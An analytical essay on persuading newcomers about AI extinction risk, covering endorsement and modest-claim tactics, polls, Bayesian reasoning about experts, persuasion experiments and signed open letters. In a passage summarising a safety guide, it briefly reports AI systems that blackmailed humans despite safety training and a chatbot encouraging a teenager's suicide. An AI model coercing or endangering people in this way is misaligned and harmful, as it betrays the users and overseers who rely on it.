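# Endorsements and modest claims in introducing AI risk to newcomers

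## The two tactics and the problem they are meant to solve

Some AI researchers and campaigners think that advanced AI carries an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control over the future. Guides and forum discussions repeatedly offer two pieces of advice for explaining this view to newcomers, people who have heard little or nothing of the arguments for it. One is to name respected people and organisations who share the concern. The other is to begin with a claim that the listener can easily accept and build from there. However, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for stating the full concern plainly.

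Newcomers matter more to campaigners than they used to. For about a decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars to get elite institutions to take AI risk seriously, and the general public was a lower priority. ControlAI, a campaign group, now pays popular video makers to cover the subject. Its YouTube channel drew about 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, says there is a "massive awareness gap with the public".

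### A ladder of four claims

"AI risk" is a loose label, and a speaker can ask for a little belief under it or a great deal. Most of what people mean by it fits on a ladder of four claims:

1. Today's AI systems fail in ways their makers did not intend.
2. Such failures grow more serious as systems grow more capable.
3. The danger of an AI catastrophe deserves priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
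4. Building superhuman AI would probably end in human extinction.

A newspaper reader can check the first claim for herself. Accepting the second requires assuming that engineers will not learn to remove the failures as fast as the systems gain power. The claim about priority concerns harm on a larger scale, but a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe might be enough to justify it. The claim about extinction requires a high probability of one specific outcome. So a person can sincerely hold that AI deserves priority while denying that extinction is likely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, appears to hold both views. In a remark reproduced in ControlAI's guide for supporters, *Talking to friends and the public*, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%.

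Discrepancy is the distance between what a message claims and what the listener already believes. A claim is modest when its discrepancy is small and strong when it is large, so its strength depends partly on the listener. For most audiences, the claim at the bottom of the ladder is modest and the one at the top is strong. A software engineer may find the bottom claim too obvious to be worth saying and still dispute the top one.

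### Why the upper claims meet dismissal

In August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, Marcel2 (2022) asked members of an online forum for help in *How/When Should One Introduce AI Risk Arguments*. He had tried to raise AI risk with friends and co-workers, but he worried that he sounded obsessive and thought some of the conversations had failed. He wanted the shortest chain of reasoning from "what is AI" to a real chance of catastrophe this century, along with quotes, analogies and examples that would make people open to the idea. He mainly got reading lists. One person recommended a long report as the best introduction but conceded that it was probably too long for a beginner.

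In another reply, Tyler Harris diagnoses the problem better. He had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risks, partly to learn how AI could threaten humanity. He observed that anyone can picture an asteroid, a nuclear war or a pandemic ending civilisation, so a writer needn't explain how, but most people can't picture how AI would do it. They think of *The Terminator*, which makes them even more dismissive. Ord rated AI the greatest risk by a wide margin, so Harris was puzzled that so little of the book explained how AI could cause a catastrophe.

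The lack of a precedent and the lack of a mechanism are separate obstacles. Pandemics and nuclear weapons have killed many people, so a listener who knows no virology or physics can still reason from history. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Superhuman AI has no such history, so a listener who also lacks a plausible account of how software could overpower people has only films to go on.

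The association with films may have weakened since 2022. When Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 29% named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, and only 8% named robots or science fiction (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may think of different things when they hear "AI" and when they hear "AI could kill everyone". And even if they do think of chatbots, a chatbot that helps with letters and homework hardly seems more likely to end the world than a film robot does.

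### How unfamiliar the idea still is

Pew Research Center found that 96% of Americans had heard of AI and 48% had heard a lot about it, up from 26% in 2022. Familiarity with the danger is harder to measure, but worry about it was common by the autumn of 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Two weeks earlier, the research firm Public First had polled 2,064 adults for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% of them thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate one.

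There are reasons to discount these large numbers somewhat. Pollsters collected the answers during an unusual month. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger of extinction, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, closed on September 20, in which 69% said they had followed the news of companies calling for a slowdown. The wording of the questions also matters. A respondent who says she is "concerned" about extinction may mean that she finds it likely, or only that it would be very bad. When a separate YouGov survey asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming one, 41% were concerned and 45% were not.

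The trends also differ. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, then barely moved and was 52% in June 2026. But according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

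A respondent can answer all of these questions without ever having heard an argument. She may also have a different danger in mind from the speaker's. The ladder above is about systems that escape their makers' intentions, but when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people using it against others. The typical American newcomer of 2026 is probably already afraid of AI but unfamiliar with the reasoning, which makes the problem different from the one Marcel2 had in 2022. All these polls are American, so we can infer little from them about newcomers elsewhere.

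### The two tactics in practice

An endorsement is a public statement by a named person or organisation that a claim is true or that a concern deserves attention. A speaker who uses the endorsement tactic cites such statements as a reason to take the claim seriously, usually before the listener has heard the argument for it. A speaker who uses the modest-claim tactic starts with a claim close to what the listener already believes, secures agreement, and then moves to stronger claims in steps small enough for the listener to follow. Some speakers never move beyond the modest claim, and so substitute it for the strong one. The published guides recommend continuing to the stronger claims.

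*How to discuss AI Risks*, a guide from the research and advocacy non-profit Center for AI Safety, advises speakers to begin with values that everyone shares, such as wanting cars that don't blow up and medicines without surprises, and then describe real incidents, such as AI systems that blackmailed humans despite safety training, or ChatGPT encouraging a teenage user to commit suicide. From there, in the guide's words, it is "a small step" to observe that future systems will be far more capable, with higher stakes. The Center's shorter version, *How to Talk About AI Safety*, keeps the same order and uses self-driving crashes and harmful chatbot advice as its incidents.

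The step may not be small. It goes from the first claim on the ladder to at least the second, and the listener must assume that the failures will persist. One of the incidents in the longer guide, fraudsters deceiving executives with deepfakes, doesn't belong on the ladder at all, because the software does exactly what the fraudsters want. That example gives a listener good reason to worry about criminals, as most Americans already do, but no particular reason to worry about losing control of AI.

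The longer guide also offers a two-sentence core pitch: many experts believe that we will soon create AIs far smarter than humans, and there is a good chance that we won't be able to control what they do. This combines an endorsement with a fairly strong claim, which is a little at odds with the advice to stay with present-day incidents. Strictly, the pitch attributes only the forecast about capability to experts, and the claim about danger is the speaker's own.

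ControlAI gives endorsements a larger role. Its guide supplies quotations from industry leaders (Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Amodei) and from scientists (Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI). If the listener is sceptical, the guide advises the speaker to grant that scepticism is reasonable and then point out that the people who build these systems are raising the alarm themselves. The guide divides the conversation into three stages: what AI can do now, near-future problems that people already worry about, and longer-term risks. It recommends expert quotations in the last stage, which makes sense because the speaker can no longer point to actual events there and has to rely more on testimony. Comparisons with nuclear power, bridge building and climate change also help by giving the listener a precedent where AI has none.

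Besides the two tactics, both guides include advice to listen first, avoid jargon, admit uncertainty and offer some hope. So if a conversation that follows either guide goes well, that is poor evidence for either tactic.

### Authority, numbers and one's own group

Speakers often treat endorsement as one thing. It bundles at least three, and they work on different beliefs.

An expert's authority depends on source credibility, meaning how expert and how trustworthy the listener thinks the endorser is. Hinton's Nobel Prize is evidence of his expertise rather than his trustworthiness. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of adults said they had not much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, whom ControlAI's guide lists first among the people to quote. The poll does not show whether the same adults would disbelieve a chief executive who warns against his own product.

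The number of people who agree is a different kind of evidence. A consensus message reports how many experts accept a claim, and it persuades because so many informed people seem unlikely to make the same mistake. Social proof, the tendency to take what other people believe or do as evidence of what is right, is broader and does not require the others to be experts. The one-sentence statement of 2023 that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war had both famous names and a long list of signatures. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* similarly mentions hundreds of top AI scientists, Nobel laureates and company chiefs in a single sentence. Combining prestige and numbers is natural in a pamphlet, but an experiment that did so could not show which of them had persuaded people.

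Approval from the listener's own group does not require expertise or a large number of endorsers. A senator, a pastor or a union leader may know nothing about machine learning and still show followers that people like them can hold this view without embarrassment. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, who share almost no supporters, have both called for federal action on AI, as The Straits Times notes. How much this kind of approval matters depends partly on how partisan the subject has become, and polls conflict on that. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. But in Politico's poll, 17% of both the left and the right thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and CBS News found that views did not closely follow party.

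### What the speaker wants from the listener

A speaker may want the listener to take her seriously, which only means not writing her off and being willing to hear more. She may want the listener to believe a claim on the ladder, or to feel concern, which can exist with very little belief. Or she may want the listener to support a policy or take action, such as voting or changing careers.

People often have one of these without the next. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction likely but did not place AI in their top two. These figures suggest that a speaker who persuaded a doubtful listener of the risk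 would usually not change which issues she votes on.

Support for policy can also exceed belief in the risk. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of adults backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, a far larger share than the 27% of voters who expect extinction. A campaigner who wants such standards may not need the upper half of the ladder. One who wants a halt has less public support. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause, and CBS News found very few people who would stop AI altogether.

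A tactic can therefore serve one aim and damage another. Talking about chatbot failures might get a listener to pay attention and support product testing, but also convince her that product testing is all the problem requires. The Center for AI Safety suggests mentioning that engineers and policymakers are already developing safeguards, so that the topic feels solvable. This could keep a listener from despair, or it could persuade her that other people are already dealing with the problem. A tactic backfires, in the sense used here, if it leaves the audience less persuaded, less trusting or less useful to the cause than if the speaker had not used it. A speaker can only recognise this once she has decided which outcome she wants. Recruiting researchers is the most demanding aim, because a list of eminent names may be enough to win a vote but doesn't help a young engineer choose which problem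 to work on.

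## How an endorsement changes what a listener believes

Suppose a newcomer becomes a little more worried after hearing that Geoffrey Hinton fears an AI catastrophe. She may have treated his endorsement as evidence. Someone who knows the field is more likely to raise the alarm if the danger is real, so his alarm is a reason to think it is. Or she may simply have relied on a rule of thumb, such as "experts are usually right", because she lacked the time or knowledge to check the argument.

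These accounts can both be true, since a rule of thumb may be a rough way of following the evidence. But they differ on what makes an endorsement strong. A listener who treats endorsements as evidence should care whether the experts formed their views independently and how the speaker chose those experts. If the listener uses endorsements as a shortcut, a long list of impressive names may be persuasive even if it contains little information.

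### Endorsement as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the amount by which an endorsement should move someone. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the endorsement if the claim is true ÷ chance of the endorsement if it is false)

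Suppose a listener gives a claim about AI a 2% chance of being true, so her odds are 2 to 98. She thinks an expert would agree with the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 20%, or 3. When she hears one expert agree, her odds triple to 6 to 98, which is a probability of about 5.8%.

If three experts agree and each reached that view independently, she multiplies her odds by 3 three times, which raises them to 54 to 98, or about 36%. That is a large change from three short quotations, and it depends heavily on the experts' independence. If all three had read the same book and accepted its argument, then after hearing from one, the listener should expect the other two to agree whether or not the argument is sound. Their agreement adds almost nothing, so she should stay near 5.8%.

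Real cases probably lie in between. An expert who reads a bad argument may notice the flaw, so his acceptance of it is some evidence for the conclusion. If each of the two later experts were 1.5 times as likely to accept the argument when its conclusion was true as when it was false, the combined ratio would be 6.75 and the listener would end up about 12% confident in the conclusion. She usually can't tell which case she is in, because a list of names doesn't show how the people on it came to their views.

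The same fraction defines source credibility more exactly. Expertise raises the top number, because a competent person is more likely to notice a real danger, and trustworthiness lowers the bottom one, because an honest person is less likely to announce a danger that isn't there. An expert who would sound the alarm whether or not the danger was real has a ratio of 1 and should move nobody, however much he knows. The fraction also helps explain when warnings from company chiefs, whom most Americans distrust, should persuade. Two listeners can both reason correctly and still respond differently to a chief executive's warning about his own product, because they assume different motives. One who thinks the warning loses him business should be impressed by it, while one who suspects he is advertising the product's power should mostly ignore it.

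There is some evidence that people reason about experts in this way. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey experiment on climate change with a nationally representative sample of 2,545 Americans. A control group of 847 saw five hypothetical levels of agreement among climate scientists, from 50% to 99%, and at each level rated the chance that humans cause climate change and how skilled and how biased the scientists were. With each extra percentage point of agreement, belief rose by 0.24 points on average, the rated skill of the scientists in the majority by 0.15, and their rated bias by 0.11. Both inferences make sense, because a field might approach unanimity either when skilled people have found the truth or when everyone in it leans the same way.

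In that sample, inferences about the scientists accounted for about 45% of the effect of agreement on belief. In two further samples the share was 40% and 9%, so its size is very uncertain. Participants also differed widely. About a quarter became less convinced on average as agreement rose, and 54% lowered their belief when hypothetical agreement went from 97% to 99%. Some of these drops must be noise, since people who answer nearly the same question five times won't be perfectly consistent. But a few participants may have found near-unanimity suspicious.

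Orchinik and colleagues also gave some participants a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science, which raised belief by a further 2.4 points out of 100. Instead of relying on an expert's title, a speaker on AI risk could similarly explain what the expert has worked on and why that work bears on the question, though the gain would probably be small.

### How the speaker chose the experts

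In the calculation above, the listener heard from experts chosen at random. In practice, a speaker chooses whom to quote, which can remove most of the quotations' value as evidence.

This again assumes that each expert independently agrees 60% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. An expert who declines to agree is now evidence too. Experts decline 40% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false, so each one who declines halves the odds that the claim is true. The table shows how likely a listener who starts at 2% should then think the claim is.

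| What the listener learns | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three experts, picked at random, all agree | 27 | 36% |
| The speaker found at least three who agree among ten | 3.1 | 5.9% |
| The speaker found at least three who agree among a hundred | 1.0 | 2.0% |
| Exactly three of ten agree | 0.21 | 0.4% |
| Exactly six of ten agree | 46 | 48% |

A speaker with a hundred experts to choose from could find three supporters even if the claim were false, so three quotations should not change the listener's belief. If she then learned that only three out of ten experts had agreed, she should become more sceptical than she was at the start. A consensus message can therefore be much better evidence than a few quotations, because it also shows how many experts did not agree.

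Choosing supporters isn't necessarily dishonest. ControlAI's guide quotes people who are alarmed, as any campaign guide would. The problem also shrinks when the endorsers belong to a small group that the speaker did not define. Three people shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now warn of catastrophe, while the third, Yann LeCun, has dismissed the idea. On the numbers used here, a listener who starts at 2% moves to about 16% if she hears only about Hinton and Bengio, and to about 8% if she hears about all three. The honest version, which includes LeCun, still raises her probability fourfold, and she won't feel misled when she comes across him later.

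These numbers are illustrations. Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for an AI expert's opinion, and it may vary with how surprising the claim is.

### Endorsement as a shortcut

Few listeners do this arithmetic. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the best-known theory of what listeners do instead, the elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" means thinking about the merits of a message's arguments. People elaborate more when they have the motivation, such as when the subject affects them, and the ability, which requires enough knowledge and freedom from distractions.

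When a listener has both the motivation and the ability to think about a message, persuasion takes what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route. She examines the reasons and changes her mind if she finds them good. When either motivation or ability is low, persuasion takes the peripheral route, and she relies on cues that need little thought, such as the speaker's reputation or the number of people who agree. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and most listeners are somewhere between them. Beliefs formed by the central route should last longer, survive counterarguments better and have more influence on what people do.

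Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the idea in 1981 with a proposal to make university students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some students believed their university might introduce the exam the next year, while others believed it would come in ten years, after they had left. The experimenters attributed the proposal either to a high-school class or to a commission led by a Princeton professor, and supported it with either strong or weak arguments. Students who expected to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the source made more difference to those who would not have to take it.

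Chaiken (1980) drew a closely related distinction between processing a message in detail and using simple rules, or heuristics. Her version makes explicit the rule that experts tend to be right. To use it, a listener only has to believe it and notice that an expert is speaking, even if they don't admire the expert.

A newcomer to AI risk can't easily judge an argument about how a machine might come to pursue goals its makers did not choose, and she may think the danger is remote. The model predicts that she will lean on endorsements and that a weak argument will do the speaker little harm. It also predicts that her new belief will be shallow, so she may drop it when the next expert disagrees. Making the subject more relevant to her would motivate her to think about the argument but wouldn't give her the technical knowledge to judge it, so a frightened newcomer might still rely on cues such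 as endorsements.

A machine-learning engineer has both the knowledge and a personal stake in the answer, so the model predicts that she will look at the argument and give a famous name little weight. The evidence account predicts the same thing for a different reason: once she has checked an argument herself, learning that someone else accepts it adds little. So if engineers do ignore endorsements, that won't show which account is right. A better test would be whether newcomers discount experts who all repeat one argument, or experts a campaigner picked. None of the experiments below tests this directly.

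The model also allows for a case between these extremes, in which a listener who hasn't yet decided whether a subject deserves her attention may take an expert's concern as a reason to think about it. The endorsement leads her to consider the argument, and if she is persuaded, it is by the argument itself. This may be the most useful thing an endorsement can do for a speaker on AI risk, whose first difficulty is often that listeners dismiss the subject.

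### Credible and non-credible sources

In the classic experiment on credibility, described in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four short articles on antihistamine drugs, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Different students read identical articles with different names at the end. Some saw the article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine credited to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others saw it credited to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% trusted.

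The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and again four weeks later. Only 61 attended all three sessions, giving 244 article readings, half of them with a credible source. Hovland and Weiss measured the net change in opinion, which is the percentage of cases where a student moved towards the article's position minus the percentage where a student moved away. It was 23.0% for credible sources and 6.6% for the other sources.

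The source's name had no clear effect on what the students learned. They answered 84% of the factual questions correctly after reading a credible source and 82% after reading a non-credible one such as *Pravda*. But the name strongly affected their judgement of the reasoning. Among students who already agreed with an article and saw a credible source, 72% thought the facts justified its conclusion, compared with 37% of those who had not agreed and saw a non-credible source.

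Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. Agreement with the credible sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the non-credible ones had risen by 7.4, leaving net changes of about 12% and 14%. Hovland and Weiss suggest that readers remember an article's content for longer than they connect it with its source. As the connection weakens, so does the reason for rejecting the content. Psychologists call the delayed rise in agreement the sleeper effect.

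This is a small study, and the effect varied widely by topic. The gap was large for submarines (36% against zero), but for cinemas a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. No group read the articles without a source, so we can't tell how much Oppenheimer helped and how much *Pravda* hurt. Hovland and Weiss attributed the difference mainly to readers rejecting the untrustworthy sources. If they are right, a speaker gains more by avoiding endorsers the listener distrusts than by finding more distinguished ones.

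A speaker also should not count on distrust to fade. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), a meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments, found that delayed persuasion was greater when both the arguments and the reason for distrust had a strong effect at first. It was also greater when people were more able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for distrust after the message. The Yale booklets met the last condition because they gave the name at the end. A campaigner who opens with a quotation from a distrusted executive gives listeners the reason for distrust before the message.

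It is more worrying for the endorsement tactic that a good source's advantage also fades. In the Yale figures, about half of the initial change disappeared within a month. The advantage may fade more slowly when people strongly associate the source with a position. Hovland and Weiss chose sources that could plausibly have argued either side, and they expected no sleeper effect when a listener thinks of the source whenever she thinks of the issue. People who follow the news might associate Hinton with AI risk in this way, but most newcomers won't have made the connection.

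### What other people do

Noah Goldstein, Robert Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius tested social proof in 2008 with cards in the bathrooms of an American hotel. When a card asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, about 35% did. When a card said that most guests reused their towels, about 44% did. In a second experiment, the most effective card referred to people who had stayed in the same room. About 49% of guests who saw that card reused their towels, compared with 37% of those who saw the environmental appeal.

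The result for the same room is hard to explain if guests treat other people's behaviour as evidence, because previous occupants of room 312 don't know more about towels or the environment than the guests in room 313. The guests' behaviour looks more like a shortcut, in which people copy those who resemble them or share their situation, even when the resemblance is trivial.

Later research has given the finding mixed support. Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter repeated the study in two German hotels in 2014 and found that cards about other guests did no better than the ordinary environmental card. Guests there reused their towels at a high rate anyway, which left less room for improvement. In 2016, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Tahira Jamil and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers pooled the experiments and concluded that the combined evidence favoured the message about other guests, although several of the studies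 had not shown a clear effect on their own. The effect probably exists but is smaller and less dependable than the original study suggests.

The hotel towel studies also involve a very different situation from a conversation about AI. The card asks for a trivial action and doesn't require the guest to believe anything new. A speaker who mentions that most Americans are concerned about AI may make it less embarrassing for a newcomer to be concerned too, but the hotel studies provide no evidence about whether this would also make her think that a catastrophe is likely.

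### Messages about expert agreement

Researchers have studied consensus messages much more extensively, mostly on climate change. In a typical experiment, they take people who underestimate the share of climate scientists who think humans are warming the planet, tell half of them that the share is 97%, and compare the two halves.

van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, pooled 43 such experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, ran one large experiment with 10,527 people. Both teams report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. An effect of 0.47 would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 68th percentile,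 and an effect of 0.10 only to about the 54th.

| Outcome | 43 pooled experiments | 27-country experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Belief in the scientific claim | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | – | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | – | 0.02 |

The two results agree closely. A consensus message reliably raises people's estimate of how much experts agree, and shifts their own belief by perhaps a fifth as much. In the 27-country experiment, the effect on support for action was too small to distinguish from zero, and there was weak evidence of no effect.

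Part of the first effect is reading comprehension. Someone who has just read "97%" and then has to estimate the percentage can repeat the number without having changed her mind. A campaigner who tests a message on AI risk by asking how many experts are worried would get an encouraging result, but it would be very weak evidence that the message had changed anyone's mind.

Supporters of consensus messages answer with what they call the gateway belief model. As *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes it, people first correct their estimate of expert agreement. This changes their belief and worry, which in turn increase support for action. If so, small effects on support are unsurprising, and they might still matter across a whole population. But the model assumes that perceived agreement causes the later changes rather than merely accompanying them. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*,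 a series of studies on vaccination, a consensus message raised perceived agreement by around ten percentage points, but the experiments did not show that this increased support for vaccination.

Other results are more favourable. Lyons, Mérola and colleagues (2024), in *When experts matter*, tested consensus messages on 5,087 people in Spain. The messages had no effect on beliefs about vaccines, but those about genetically modified food increased the belief that it is safe and reduced support for a ban. So consensus messages can change attitudes to policy, at least on a subject where many people are mistaken. They can also change behaviour. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* cites a large field study in the Czech Republic in which a consensus message increased the uptake of COVID-19 vaccines.

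There are two reasons to expect larger effects on newcomers to AI risk. First, the participants in the 27 countries already put scientific agreement at about 85% on average, so they had little to learn from the message. Someone who had assumed that no serious scientist worries about AI would learn much more from an endorsement. Second, Većkalov and colleagues found that the message corrected perceptions more among people who were unfamiliar with it. To their surprise, it also worked better among those with less trust in climate scientists, apparently because these people had started with lower estimates.

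There are also reasons to expect smaller effects for AI risk. AI experts are far more divided about catastrophe than climate scientists are about warming, so an honest speaker can't cite a figure like 97%. Climate change is also already happening, while AI risk is a forecast. Većkalov and colleagues tested a second message, closer to what an AI campaigner wants to convey, which added that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. It didn't increase worry or support for action any more than the 97% figure alone. People may already have had a fairly accurate idea of the 88% figure, which they underestimated by only about four points. The researchers also raise the possibility that 88% is too low to convince anyone. If so, percentages could be a poor choice for AI risk, and a speaker might do better to name particular experts and explain their reasons.

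### Changing the name on a message

In all the consensus experiments, one group gets information that the other lacks. To isolate the effect of the source, an experimenter has to keep the message the same and change only its apparent source, as Hovland and Weiss did. Two recent online experiments did this, and both found little effect.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short favourable or unfavourable text about AI's effect on the environment, which cited either a scientist's work or a news article. The fifth, a control group, read nothing. Before the experiment, the control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from news media at 47, so we might expect the texts citing a scientist to be more persuasive.

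In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, texts changed people's view of AI's environmental impact about as much when they cited the news as when they cited scientists. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable text raised that view by 20.4 points when it cited scientists and by 20.7 when it cited the news. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points respectively. The study measured many outcomes, and the cited source made a statistically significant difference to only one, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

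But the experiment was a weak test. Both versions gave the same precise figures, and the news article was reporting research, so readers may have credited scientists either way. The news media are also far less distrusted than *Pravda* was at Yale. And the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The unfavourable text raised support for regulating AI companies by 7.6 points when the source was a scientist and 3.3 points when it was a news article, a difference that could be real or noise.

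In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans messages written by an AI model. The messages supported four policies that few people hold firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that a human policy expert had written the message, others that an expert AI model had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. The great majority believed what they were told about the author.

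The messages increased support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Attributing them to an AI instead of a human expert reduced that increase by 1.04 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.89 to a gain of 0.80. Comparing the human expert with no author is more relevant to the endorsement tactic. The published estimates imply that attributing the message to the expert added only about one point, roughly a tenth of the effect of the message by itself.

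The experiment shows that an expert author adds little to a message that already cites expert endorsements. It doesn't show how much those endorsements contributed, because Gallegos and colleagues had told the model to use evidence and expert endorsement in the text that every group read. The participants resembled newcomers in having weak opinions to begin with, which makes the result more relevant to introducing AI risk, but the policies were fairly ordinary. Readers can judge for themselves whether colleges should pay athletes, so they have less reason to look for guidance than someone who hears for the first time that AI might cause human extinction.

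Participants in both experiments had also agreed to read the text before they knew who was behind it, but a speaker on AI risk has no such agreement from her audience. If a famous name helps mainly by persuading people to listen at all, an experiment that pays everyone to read to the end can't detect that effect.

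## Public statements on AI risk signed by well-known people

Since 2015, campaigners have written brief statements on AI risk and collected signatures from well-known people. Most newcomers will never hear a signatory such as Geoffrey Hinton explain why he is worried, so a speaker who wants to cite him needs something short that he has agreed to in public.

Everyone who signs a public statement has to sign the same text, and each potential signatory has a limit on what she is willing to endorse. If the text goes past that limit, she won't sign. Organisers therefore have to choose between claiming more and getting more people to sign. Five statements show how they have made that choice.

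| Statement | Danger described | Request | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust and beneficial AI, January 2015 | Unspecified "pitfalls" | More research | Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Stephen Hawking |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation | A halt of at least six months in training the most powerful systems | Bengio, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak |
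| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | Global priority, with no particular policy | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A range from economic obsolescence to extinction, in the preamble only | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI progress that people can't understand or control | Government help in developing the tools to slow down | Amodei and over 1,100 other AI company employees |

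The texts differ in how bad a danger they describe and in how much action they ask for. Organisers can make a text easier to sign by being vague about either. The extinction statement named the worst outcome but was vague about what to do, which is probably why the heads of the companies building AI were still willing to sign it.

### Vague about the danger or vague about the remedy

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a vaguely worded open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It recommended research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do" and did not mention extinction. More than 70 researchers had signed by January 11, when CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, announced the letter in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed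 11,000. Yann LeCun, who has dismissed the idea of an AI catastrophe, signed it, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is hard to think of a stronger claim about AI that all three would sign.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for much more. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The letter covered a wide range of worries, so people could sign it whether they feared job losses or a loss of control. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Yoshua Bengio, Musk, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture.

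The request to pause giant AI experiments was specific, but it still left room for misunderstanding. Within days the organisers published the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023), explaining that they did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. They added that these answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. Signed texts generally have this problem, because signatories agree to the words but not to anyone's later explanation of them.

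Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* named extinction as a risk but did not propose a policy. In the preamble, the Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. Common knowledge means that people hold a belief, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. An expert who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish could now see that Hinton and Bengio agreed with her, and her colleagues could see it too.

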